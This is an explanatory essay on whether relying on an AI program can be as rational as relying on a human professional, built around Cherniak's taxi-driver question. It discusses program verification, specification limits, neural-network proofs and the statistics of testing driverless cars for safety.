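# Whether it is rational to rely on an AI program as much as on a human professional

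## The question of the taxi driver and the argument behind it

Philosophers of computer science ask whether it is rational to rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) program as much as on a human professional. The question concerns work in which one party does the job and another suffers the consequences of a mistake, such as driving a taxi or diagnosing an infection. Large programs contain errors, nobody knows how to find all of them, and a program able to do whatever a human can do would presumably be very large. This seems to be a reason for caution, but people take taxis every day even though nobody has checked the drivers' minds for errors either.

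In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in April 1988, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked whether, if somebody built a fully intelligent program, people could "rationally rely on it as much as we depend on a human taxi driver". He called it a "peculiar possibility" that such a program might rightfully remain "a toy or laboratory curiosity", but he did not assert that it would. The question comes up in passing in an article about cognitive science, the study of the mind as a system that processes information. The article's thesis is that nobody could reasonably establish that a program correctly and completely models the human mind.

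### Five terms

A bug is a defect in a program that makes it behave wrongly in some situations. If a calendar app mishandles 29 February, its user may not encounter the bug for almost four years. In a program that learns its behaviour from data, the defect may have no single location in the code. Engineers distinguish the defect from its effects. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call the cause a fault, the wrong state it produces inside the system an error, and the wrong service that reaches the user a failure. A fault can stay dormant until something triggers it.

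Behaviour can only be called wrong against a standard. For a program, that standard is its specification, an exact statement of what it should do in every situation it may meet. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a phone app that filters out calls from call centres. The customer only has to ask for the annoying calls to stop, but the specification must require the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every set number of days, check each incoming call against it, and block the call if the number is on the list or put it through if not.

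Verification means showing, by proof or by exhaustive checking, that a program meets its specification. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs has four combinations of switch positions, and an electrician who tries all four has verified the wiring. The encyclopedia entry also uses the word for ordinary testing, in which someone runs the program on some inputs and watches what happens. Only the narrower sense matters for the taxi, because testing some inputs does not show how the program will behave on the rest.

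Reliability is the probability that a system performs adequately over a stated amount of use in stated conditions, such as the probability that an old car starts every morning of a cold January. Avižienis and colleagues define it more briefly as "continuity of correct service". Reliability comes in degrees, and a program with many bugs can still be highly reliable if users seldom run into them.

A user who relies on someone or something acts on the assumption that it will perform as needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the philosopher Richard Holton's account, in which a person who relies on something happening plans on the supposition that it will, and may still have doubts. Someone who sets a single alarm clock before an early flight relies on the clock, even if she doubts its battery. Most philosophers distinguish this from trust, because a clock that fails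 its owner has not betrayed her. So the passenger in Cherniak's taxi need not be certain of arriving, and the question is whether it makes sense for her to get in.

### Why a program for the whole mind would hide its errors

Cherniak complained that cognitive science ignored scale. Theorists worked out a model of the mind on very small cases and then assumed it would extend to a whole person. One of his examples is the demand that a rational person keep all her beliefs consistent. The textbook way to check *n* logically independent statements for consistency is a truth table, which has 2ⁿ rows. For 138 statements, that is more than 3 × 10⁴¹ rows. A machine that started at the big bang and checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished.

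He therefore asked how large the program of a mind would be, supposing, as many cognitive scientists did, that a system of rules and representations captures much of the mind. Cherniak arrived at about three million elements:

| Part of the mind | Elements |
|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| Facts and common sense | 100,000 |
| Memories of one's own life | 2,000,000 |
| Goals | 100,000 |
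| Visual patterns | 200,000 |
| Patterns for hearing and the other senses | 200,000 |
| Motor skills | 200,000 |
| Total | about 3,000,000 |

The largest entry comes from a rough calculation. A life of 70 years has about 36 million minutes. If a third of them are spent in dreamless sleep, and a person learns one new thing in each remaining minute but forgets nine tenths of those things, somewhat over two million memories are left. Cherniak claimed accuracy only to within a couple of orders of magnitude and worked with a range of one to ten million. He also checked that a brain could store that many. The human cortex has roughly 5 × 10¹³ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a fifth of them store elements of this kind, each of ten million elements gets about a million synapses, enough for some 60 pages of text at one bit per synapse. A taxi program could presumably do without most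 of a 70-year autobiography, which would reduce the total to about 900,000, still a great deal to check.

He expected any program for the whole human mind to have four features, the first of which is great size. The studies he drew on found around one bug in every 100 statements of code, even after proper testing, and that corrections tend to contain more mistakes than the code they replace. Elsewhere in the paper he imagines ten million elements of 100 statements each. At that rate, the resulting billion statements would contain ten million bugs. This calculation is not his, and both the bug rate and the number of statements are uncertain, but it gives an idea of how much debugging such a program would need.

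Cherniak attributed the trouble to the structure of programs and not only their size, since computer hardware is also enormous and rarely fails. A manufacturer can test a disk by sampling the material, because its parts are more or less independent of one another. In a program, each state can lead to many others, and the number of possible routes grows so fast that nobody could try them all. A program for a mind would also be holistic, meaning that its beliefs bear on one another. A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed will go on to misjudge the route, the arrival time and the fare, and someone who notices the wrong fare will have to trace the mistake back through many steps. Cherniak called such a system a "failure amplifier". Programmers normally limit the damage by dividing software into self-contained modules, but he thought that the connectedness of thought restricts how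 far they can do so. People have some protection because they fail to draw many of the consequences of their beliefs and keep some beliefs in separate compartments, so a mistake in one place doesn't affect everything else.

Exact reasoning takes too long, as the truth table shows, so people must rely on what Cherniak called quick-and-dirty procedures, which need little computation but give some wrong answers and miss some right ones. Any wrong answer from an exact procedure is evidence of a bug, but a shortcut gives some wrong answers even when it works as intended, so the tester has to decide how many are acceptable and in which cases. That depends on what people want the program for, which Cherniak doubted anyone could spell out.

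The last feature is that the program would be a kludge, a patchwork of inelegant, special-purpose rules. A kludge need not be quick-and-dirty, since a program's elegance doesn't determine whether it is correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor had urged that a theory of the mind should consist of a few powerful principles, as classical mechanics does. If the mind were like that, and neatly modular, one could check its program much as logicians prove things about a formal system. In a patchwork, a checker who approves one rule learns little about the next. Cherniak treated the choice between these two pictures as an open empirical question, though he clearly leaned towards the patchwork.

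### Calculators that people are right to use

None of this shows that people should avoid software with bugs, and Cherniak's main example is the pocket calculator. He reported that the square-root function on a microprocessor sometimes gave answers that were wrong by an order of magnitude. He also cited William Kahan of the University of California at Berkeley, whom the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's describes as the architect of the standard for binary floating-point arithmetic. Kahan expected no calculator in the foreseeable future to be free of serious rounding errors. For example, if someone entered 10 on a ten-digit calculator of the period, took the square root fifty times and then squared the result fifty times, the display read 1 instead of 10, because after fifty roots the number is too close to 1 for ten digits to hold the difference.

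Cherniak did not conclude that people should stop using calculators. He thought they keep using them on the same rather unsystematic intuition that makes them willing to build bridges. They can be reasonably certain that the bad cases are quarantined and that they will recognize one if they meet it. He uses "quarantine" to mean confining known bugs by not using the system where it is known to fail. Hardly anyone has a reason to take fifty square roots in a row, and anyone who did and saw 1 instead of 10 would notice the error.

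A clearer case came six years after the paper, in the autumn of 1994, when news broke that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler devised a software remedy that checks, before each division, whether the divisor is one that could cause an error. If it is, the software multiplies both numbers by a constant that makes the divisor safe without changing the answer. The chip is still defective, but the defect no longer matters because people knew exactly which divisions would go wrong and the software could avoid them.

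Cherniak acknowledged that most users of most software are not so lucky. He wrote that people bet their lives on "hunches about the probability distribution of the bad cases", and that the alternative is paralysis. He found these hunches shakier for AI programs. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, had outperformed physicians for over a decade but, as far as he could learn, had not entered regular clinical use. Even manufacturers of word processors declined to warrant that their products were fit for any purpose, a disclaimer no one would accept on car brakes.

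### The argument in steps

Cherniak never set out an argument about the taxi premise by premise. Put together from what he did write, it runs as follows.

1. Nobody can show that a fully intelligent program is correct.
2. Nobody can estimate its failure rate well, because nobody can specify which situations matter.
3. Relying on a buggy system is rational only if people know that its bad cases are rare, or can contain those cases and recognise them when they occur.
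4. So relying on a fully intelligent program is not rational where much is at stake.
5. Relying on a human driver is rational.

The four features that support premise 1 are features of the human mind. Cherniak did not claim that every very large program is unmanageable. He left open that a program with a simpler structure might produce the full range of human-level behaviour, and in that case his argument would not support premise 1. His thesis also concerns programs that model a mind. To show that such a program is correct, one would have to show that it reproduces the mind's mistakes as well as its successes. A taxi passenger only wants a program that drives well. That specification is perhaps easier to meet, although no one has stated it completely either.

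Premise 2 comes from Cherniak's remarks on sampling. Since nobody can try every input, a tester has to try a representative selection, and to choose one she needs to know which situations will come up and how much each of them matters. Richard Karp, a computer scientist who analysed shortcuts for problems far better defined than driving, asked how anyone could know what the population of problems was going to be. Cherniak thought the difficulty was partly one of principle, because which problems are worth getting right depends on human goals and needs, and these are hard to define exactly. The word "well" in premise 2 therefore matters, because a rough estimate might be available and might be enough.

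Premise 3 is stricter than anything he wrote. It requires knowledge that the bad cases are rare, whereas he thinks calculator users are right to rely on hunches. A defender of premise 3 has to explain why a hunch is good enough for a calculator or a bridge but not for an intelligent program. The natural reply is that people have long experience of how bridges fail and none of how such a program would, though that lack of experience reflects the state of the technology in 1988 as much as the nature of programs.

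Even if all three premises are true, 4 does not quite follow. Premise 3 allows two ways for reliance to be rational, and premise 2 rules out only the one that depends on knowing that bad cases are rare. Ruling out the other requires a further premise, that nobody can contain an intelligent program's bad cases or recognise them in time. Holism gives a reason to think so, since an error that spreads through connected beliefs has no obvious boundary at which to stop it, but this reason concerns only containment inside the program. A device that holds a taxi to 30 kilometres an hour limits the harm from many bugs even if nobody knows what they are, and a passenger can see that a car is drifting out of its lane without having read its code. The restriction to high stakes also matters, because premises 1 to 3 give no reason not to play chess with an unverified program.

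Cherniak did not argue for premise 5. His question presupposes it, and hardly anyone would deny it, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. On his account, the human mind is itself the huge, branching, quick-and-dirty kludge. He derived these four features from people and applied them to programs only because a program for the whole mind would have to copy them. He called the unreliability of human reasoning a "Faustian bargain", because without it people could not think at all in the time available. Nobody can show that the taxi driver's mind is free of errors. Nor can anyone list the situations that matter any better when she is at the wheel, because that difficulty comes from driving itself, whoever does it. If premises 1 to 3 rule out relying on the program, they seem to rule out relying on her as well, unless people have some knowledge of drivers, or some hold over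 them, that they lack with the program. The structure of her mind cannot make the difference, so something other than an inspection of how she thinks must justify getting into her taxi, and it is fair to ask whether a program could have the same thing in its favour.

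## Can an intelligent program be proved correct?

Premise 1 is that nobody can show that a fully intelligent program is correct. People can show that some programs are correct, and the method is easiest to see in a program that shares out sweets. Given *a* sweets and *b* children, it finds how many sweets each child gets (*q*) and how many are left over (*r*).

```
q = 0
r = a
while r ≥ b:
    r = r − b
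    q = q + 1
```

The program starts with all the sweets left over and gives every child one more as long as there are enough to go round. With 17 sweets and 5 children, it stops when each child has *q* = 3 sweets and *r* = 2 are left over. The specification requires that for any whole numbers of sweets *a* ≥ 0 and children *b* > 0, the program stops with *a* = *qb* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *b*.

The proof relies on the equation *a* = *qb* + *r*, which is true every time the program reaches the third line. It is true at the start, when *q* is 0 and *r* is *a*. Each pass subtracts *b* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*, and since (*q* + 1)*b* + (*r* − *b*) = *qb* + *r*, the equation stays true. The program subtracts only when *r* is at least *b*, so *r* never falls below 0. Each pass also reduces *r* by at least 1, so the program must eventually stop, and it stops only when *r* is less than *b*. Establishing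 the same thing by testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would take more than 580 years at a billion pairs a second, because there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

The proof establishes correctness only if the specification is complete. If its author forgets to require *b* > 0, the proof fails, because the program runs for ever when there are no children. If she forgets to require *r* < *b*, she can "prove" the correctness of a program that leaves all the sweets on the table, since *q* = 0 and *r* = *a* satisfy her other requirements. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether anyone can write a complete specification of what an intelligent program should do.

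### The dispute over proof

The method is nearly as old as the computer. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, says that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct in this way, Turing in 1948, and that Floyd gave the method its general form in 1967. By the 1970s some computer scientists wanted programmers to use it routinely. McCarthy (1978), in *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education*, called it a "continuing disgrace" that people still debugged programs when they could prove them correct and have a computer check the proof. Edsger Dijkstra, the best-known advocate, wanted programmers to keep to problems they could manage intellectually and to develop each program together with its proof. Partridge and Wilks (1986), in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, quote his 1972 prediction that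 by the end of the decade people would be building systems "virtually free of bugs". That did not happen, and in 1981 David Gries, who shared Dijkstra's aims, admitted that the method had worked only on small programs.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification rested on a mistake about mathematics. A published proof does not settle whether a theorem is true. Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, referee it, restate it in their own terms and use the result elsewhere, and usually someone notices any mistakes. Nobody will do this for the proof of a payroll program, because such a proof is long, shallow and of no use for any other program. De Millo and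 colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". He would have to take the result on faith, and he still would not know what the program does outside its specification.

Their paper pleased practitioners such as Allan Pomerantz, who in a *Letter to the Editor* of 1979 was grateful for an explanation of why he need not look for proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, commenting on his own *Letter to the Editor*, granted that the paper made some excellent observations, but complained that it compared sensible engineering with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters.

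One objection to proving programs correct does not depend on how anyone views mathematics. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so someone has to translate one into the other, and no proof can cover that step. For example, if a program divides sweets among children and two are left over, the parents have to decide whether it is fair to leave them on the table or whether the youngest children should have them.

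The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, about the machine that runs the program. In *Program Verification* (1988), he accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures. He denied that they can do so for programs, because a running program is a physical process, and we can only learn from evidence what a physical process will do. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". The Pentium chip supports his conclusion, since even a program that had been proved correct would have given wrong quotients on the faulty processor.

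Computer scientists replied fiercely. The letter *Editorial Process Verification* accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field, which had never aimed for an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues that every program, including one running on real hardware, provably meets a specification that contains no requirements. This refutes the bare claim that verification is impossible, but it gives no one a reason to rely on a program. The better reply is that the gap Fetzer describes between a mathematical model and a physical thing exists throughout engineering. Engineers' calculations about a bridge also describe an idealised bridge, and people drive across the real one. Fetzer's argument shows that proof cannot deliver certainty about machines, but it applies to a lift controller as much as to an artificial mind, so it can't explain why people should be more wary of the mind.

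### When the proof is longer than the program

Cherniak's own objection is that a proof about a huge program will itself be huge, and the people who write it make mistakes too. He said that someone who doubts the program and turns to its proof has moved from the frying pan into the fire. He compared this with Gerhard Gentzen's proof that arithmetic has no contradictions, which needed methods more powerful than arithmetic itself. When someone asked the logician Alfred Tarski whether Gentzen's proof made him feel more secure, he answered, "Yes, by an epsilon". Cherniak expected the gain in confidence to level off as programs and their proofs grew.

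This worry was reasonable for proofs that people have to read, but it is much weaker for proofs that a computer checks. A proof checker can be a fairly small program, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. Experts can examine it closely, and because it is used for thousands of unrelated proofs, a mistake in it has many chances to be found. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described then applies to the checker instead of to each proof. Cherniak cited the unease about the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem as a symptom of the same problem, but in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a general-purpose proof checker had confirmed every step.

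The method also works on software that people use. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The core has about 8,700 lines of C code, the proof has about 200,000 lines, and the work took about 20 person-years. De Millo and colleagues were wrong about the "basic impossibility" of verifying any system large enough for a real-world task. Fetzer's gap remained, since the original proof assumed that the processor worked correctly and that the C code was correctly translated into machine instructions.

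But part of the regress remains, because a checker can confirm that 200,000 lines of proof are sound but not that the specification describes what people want. Someone has to judge that by reading the specification, and De Millo and colleagues pointed out that the specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves. The payroll of the French railways, for example, used more than 3,000 rates of pay, with different ones for going uphill and downhill. If the specification of an intelligent program is as long and complicated as the program, anyone who doubts the program has the same reasons to doubt the specification.

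### Software that nobody could specify or try out

The most famous case of this kind had no specification. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. Cherniak gave estimates of up to 10 million lines of code for it, at most a hundredth of what he expected a mind to need. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft, resigned from the panel advising on the software. He explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

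Parnas argued that nobody could write down the requirements, because they depended on the enemy. The attacker would choose the flight paths and decoys, could change them on the day, and would destroy an unknown part of the defending network during the battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions short of a nuclear war, and the war would be over before programmers could repair anything. In his experience, military software became reliable only through changes in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix it, and in Vietnam there were debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

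Parnas did not think proof would solve the problem. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks. Even a proof for a large enough program would have meant little to him, because there was no trustworthy specification to prove it against, and he knew of no technique for proving that a program works when unknown parts of its hardware have failed. He also explained that engineers cannot leave a safety margin in software as they do in bridges, because a tiny change in a program's input can change its output completely, whereas a slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge only slightly more.

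John McCarthy, who was impatient with the project's critics, answered that no principle of computer science rules out writing and debugging a program for any particular task (McCarthy (1985), in *Statement on SDI for RISKS*). That is true, but Parnas's argument did not depend on such a principle. He concluded that people would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) likewise argued that people would never trust the system because they could not verify it by actual use, and a country cannot give up deterrence for a defence that nobody trusts.

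An intelligent taxi program has only some of these problems. Its makers can test it on real streets with a person ready to take over, and repair it after each mistake. Other road users are unpredictable, but mostly don't want it to fail. But as with missile defence, nobody has a full list of what the program will have to deal with. Parnas's argument therefore supports premise 1 for the taxi, but gives much less reason to conclude that nobody should ride in it.

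### Tasks with no complete specification

Partridge and Wilks thought that for some tasks a full list is impossible in principle, and their main example is language. To specify a program that understands English, someone would have to state in advance which sentences are meaningful and what each of them means. But wherever they set the boundary, speakers will produce sentences outside it that others understand at once. Partridge and Wilks regarded this as an ordinary part of conversation. For example, anyone who hears for the first time that a friend has been "ghosted by her dentist" can work out roughly what happened.

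Partridge and Wilks contrasted conventional software engineering with AI research. Conventional software engineers specify the problem, prove the design, implement it and verify the result, or at least insist on a full specification and a clear right or wrong for every test. AI researchers run a program, try to understand what it did, debug it and edit it, then run it again. Partridge and Wilks called this method RUDE, for Run-Understand-Debug-Edit, and wanted AI researchers to stop being ashamed of it. They replaced correctness with adequacy. A sentence, for example, may have several more or less adequate readings in its context, and a program is adequate if its performance has no major inadequacies. They admitted that they did not yet know how to get reliable and maintainable programs this way.

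The argument about language is convincing for complete specifications, but we may still be able to prove some things about a program that handles language. The maker of a translation program cannot prove that it translates well, but she may be able to prove that it never sends the text to another computer, because that requirement does not depend on what the text means. Driving has requirements of both kinds. "Do not exceed the speed limit" is nearly exact once the limit is known, whereas "let others merge when it is reasonable" is about as open-ended as a sentence of English.

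Adequacy also allows for mistakes, and Turing seems to have thought that intelligence requires them. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. If he was right, trying to prove an intelligent program correct might seem pointless.

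The remark rests on results in logic, including Turing's own. No program can correctly answer every question of the form "does this statement follow from these axioms?", but a program can avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to leave some questions unanswered. Turing accepted in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) that a machine which makes no mistakes will sometimes fail to answer. A program that prints a theorem only after a checker has accepted the proof is as close to infallible as software gets, and if it finds hard proofs, it would be odd to deny it any intelligence.

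A taxi can't always stay silent when it is unsure, because stopping dead on a motorway is also a decision, and perhaps a fatal one. Some of its decisions will turn out badly however well it reasons, because no driver can know whether a child is about to run out from behind a parked van. But a program can make mistakes of this sort and still be correct, if its specification allows for them. De Millo and colleagues mention Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which occasionally gives a wrong answer. Mathematicians have proved that each round of the usual form of the test has at most one chance in four of missing that a number is not prime, so ten independent rounds miss it less than once in a million times. The obstacle for driving is that nobody has proved a comparable limit on how often a program will misjudge hazards on the road.

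### Bugs in a program that nobody wrote

The RUDE method resembles how people now build AI systems, except that a computer does most of the editing. In machine learning, developers choose a network of simple arithmetic units and a measure of success. A training program then adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until the network scores well on examples. Turing (1950) wanted to allow for machines that work but whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because the builders used a largely experimental method.

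It is less clear what counts as a bug in a trained network than in ordinary code. The network needs ordinary code to run it, and that code can contain ordinary bugs. But suppose the code is flawless and the network takes a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The computer does the arithmetic correctly, and no line of code departs from what a programmer intended, since no programmer chose the individual weights. This is still a bug in the sense that matters to a passenger, because the car behaves wrongly, but the developers can't correct it by finding a faulty line. They can add stickered signs to the training examples and train the network again, but this also changes its behaviour elsewhere, so they have to check that nothing else got worse.

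Cherniak expected such networks to make evaluation harder. A network's code is short and repetitive, much like the disks in his comparison of hardware with software, and an expert might well prove that it does the arithmetic correctly. But the complexity is in the weights, which such a proof does not address.

### What formal methods can prove now

People can nevertheless prove some things about the weights. A well-known example involves 45 small networks for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network has 300 units that are either active or inactive for a given input, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed how to rule out most combinations without trying them. They proved, among other things, that in a certain range of situations with another aircraft straight ahead, a network's output is never that there is no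 conflict. Such a proof covers every input in the range, and there are too many to test individually.

Researchers have since extended these methods to larger networks, but the properties they prove remain narrow. For an image classifier, the typical property is local robustness. Given a picture *x* that the network labels correctly, the proof shows that the network gives the same label to every picture *x′* in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount *ε*. This protects against faint interference with that picture, but it doesn't prove that the network recognises pedestrians. Such a proof would need a definition of "pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. Nobody can give one, which is the main reason for training a network to do the task.

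AI has meanwhile made proofs much easier to produce. In July 2025 the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that a computer could check in the language Lean. An unreliable AI system can still be useful for this work, because the checker rejects its mistakes and a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. A proof like seL4's, which took 20 person-years, may soon take far less work. Programs are harder in one respect, because they also need a specification of what they should do. Verina, a collection of 189 programming tasks from 2025, tests whether a model can write the code, the specification and the proof. The best general-purpose model in the original tests wrote correct code for well over half the tasks and a sound and complete specification for about half, but on a single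 attempt it proved fewer than one in twenty. Newer models can probably prove far more. The specification figure matters more here, because it measures agreement with specifications that people had already worked out for small, well-defined tasks, and no such specification exists for driving a taxi.

The most ambitious proposal is meant to work without a specification of intelligence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues suggest combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes count as harmful, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI's behaviour stays within the specification according to the model, possibly with a bound on the probability of harm. Nobody would need to understand how the AI works or define what it means to do its job well. This is an advantage because it is often easier to state what a system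 must not do than everything it should do.

Critics doubt that the world model can be good enough. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far more detailed models and measurements than anyone can expect to have, especially where people and their bodies are involved. This extends Fetzer's gap from the processor to the whole environment. Supporters can answer that a model need not be perfect to be useful, and that they can begin with narrow settings, such as a machine in a fenced-off part of a factory. That is a fair answer, but it does not cover open settings such as a city street, where a small calculated probability of harm is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

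### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 still looks true as a claim about complete correctness, but one of Cherniak's reasons for it is now weaker. Computers can check proofs that no person could read, so length is a smaller obstacle than he thought. The lack of a complete specification is as serious a problem as it was in 1988, and making proofs easier to produce does not remove it.

This also affects Cherniak's own reservation, that some program might match human intelligence with a much simpler structure than the human mind. Such a program would be easier to reason about, and it might avoid the patchwork and spreading errors that worry him. But a specification describes the task, so a simpler program would not make the specification simpler. Someone who found a thousand-line program that drove as well as a person would still have to say what driving well consists of before she could prove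 that the program does it.

Premise 1 is less damaging than it sounds, however, because a passenger doesn't need complete correctness. If the hardware works, engineers could plausibly prove that a small separate controller keeps the car below a certain speed and applies the brakes when she presses the emergency button. They could not prove that braking is always the right thing to do. Braking is nearly always right on an empty street, but it may be the worst thing the car could do in the fast lane of a motorway with a lorry close behind.

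## How much testing would justify relying on a program

If nobody can prove that a taxi program drives well, its makers can still test it by letting it drive and counting how often it fails. Cherniak thought this more practical than proof, but he doubted that anyone could choose a representative sample of situations for an intelligent program, a doubt reflected in premise 2. How much testing would be necessary even if choosing the sample were easy?

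### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of its trips, and that the trips are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of one trip without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* such trips in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester wants to show that *p* is below some limit *R*. If *p* were *R* or higher, the program would get through the whole test with a probability of at most (1 − *R*)ⁿ. The tester makes the test long enough to reduce this to 5%:

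(1 − *R*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *R*) ≈ 3/*R*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for a small *R*, ln(1 − *R*) is about −*R*. To show that fewer than one trip in 100 goes wrong, the program must complete about 300 trips in a row without a failure.

Statisticians say that the tester is then 95% confident, meaning that a program as bad as *R* would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this program is good. If a thousand programs take the test and all are just bad enough that they should fail, about fifty will still pass.

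*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a program would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10 according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, and the test would take 272 million miles. For the first half of 2026 the agency's early estimate is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). That would raise the test to 294 million miles, because a program needs more miles to show that it matches a lower death rate. These rates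 include drunk drivers and motorcyclists. A sober taxi driver is presumably safer than average, so comparing a program with her would take an even longer test.

### When the program has accidents

A failure-free test is the shortest possible one, and even a good program may not pass it. If a program is three times as safe as the limit, the expected number of failures in 3/*R* trials is one, and the chance of none is only about 37%. A tester who allows for some deaths needs more miles. At the 2025 rate, the same 95% standard requires:

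| Deaths allowed during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 5 | 956 million |
| 10 | 1.54 billion |

The tester has to choose the row before the test starts, because extending the test until the numbers look good gives a bad program extra chances to pass.

It takes far more driving to show that a program is better than people. Suppose that the human death rate is *H* and the program's true rate is lower by a fraction *A*. Kalra and Paddock wanted a test that a program no better than people would pass at most 5% of the time, and that the better program would pass 80% of the time. The number of miles is then approximately

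*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − *A*) / (*A*²*H*)

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a program that is 20% safer than people, this gives about 124/*H*, some forty times the 3/*H* of the failure-free test. Kalra and Paddock got 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for their fleet of 100 cars. For a 5% improvement they got 215 billion miles, which they called "almost ludicrous". The *A*² in the formula is responsible, since halving the improvement makes the test about four times as long. A program that halved the death rate would need only between one and two billion miles.

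These numbers are so large because deaths are rare. Showing that a program matches the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million failure-free miles, and showing the same for reported crashes takes 1.6 million. Even the test for deaths looks more feasible than it did in 2016, since Waymo's driverless taxis alone have driven well over 100 million miles. But testers can't simply infer the death rate from the crash rate, because a program might avoid nearly all the minor car-park collisions that people have and still, very rarely, fail to detect a lorry across the road.

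### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met the same difficulty earlier in aviation, where it is much worse. Regulators may require that a critical airliner system have at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing catastrophically during a flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a system for a ten-hour flight. It would fail once in ten billion hours on average, so a tester with a single copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is 114 years.

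Each time programmers remove a bug, the program fails less often. To save time, a tester could extrapolate from this trend to predict when the program will be good enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at the US space agency NASA, tried this with data from an experiment in which removing six bugs had cut one program's chance of failing on a given input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

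*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging slows down in this way. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and those that remain seldom cause any. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a record without failures justifies for someone who starts with no opinion about the program. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a year without failure justifies even odds on another. Even odds on a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of testing without failure.

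The taxi needs far less reliability than this. At 25 miles an hour, the 2025 death rate is about one death in 3.6 million hours of driving, nearly 3,000 times as frequent as the failures that Butler and Finelli considered. On their scale, human drivers have only moderate reliability. A large fleet of taxis could complete tests that would take a small one years or centuries, but no conceivable fleet of test aircraft would be large enough to test for the failure rate that Butler and Finelli considered.

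Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought the argument's basic message valid, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what people can learn by testing. The limit depends on the system and changes with technology. For instance, fast computers can now simulate enormous numbers of trials, but a tester then has to worry about whether the simulator recognises failures correctly and whether it is accurate, since almost any driving program will seem safe if the simulated pedestrians always look before crossing.

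### Starting with some confidence

So far the tester has used only the test results. In practice engineers know more, such as how earlier versions performed and whether the brakes have a separate controller. Bayesian statistics combines this prior knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed.

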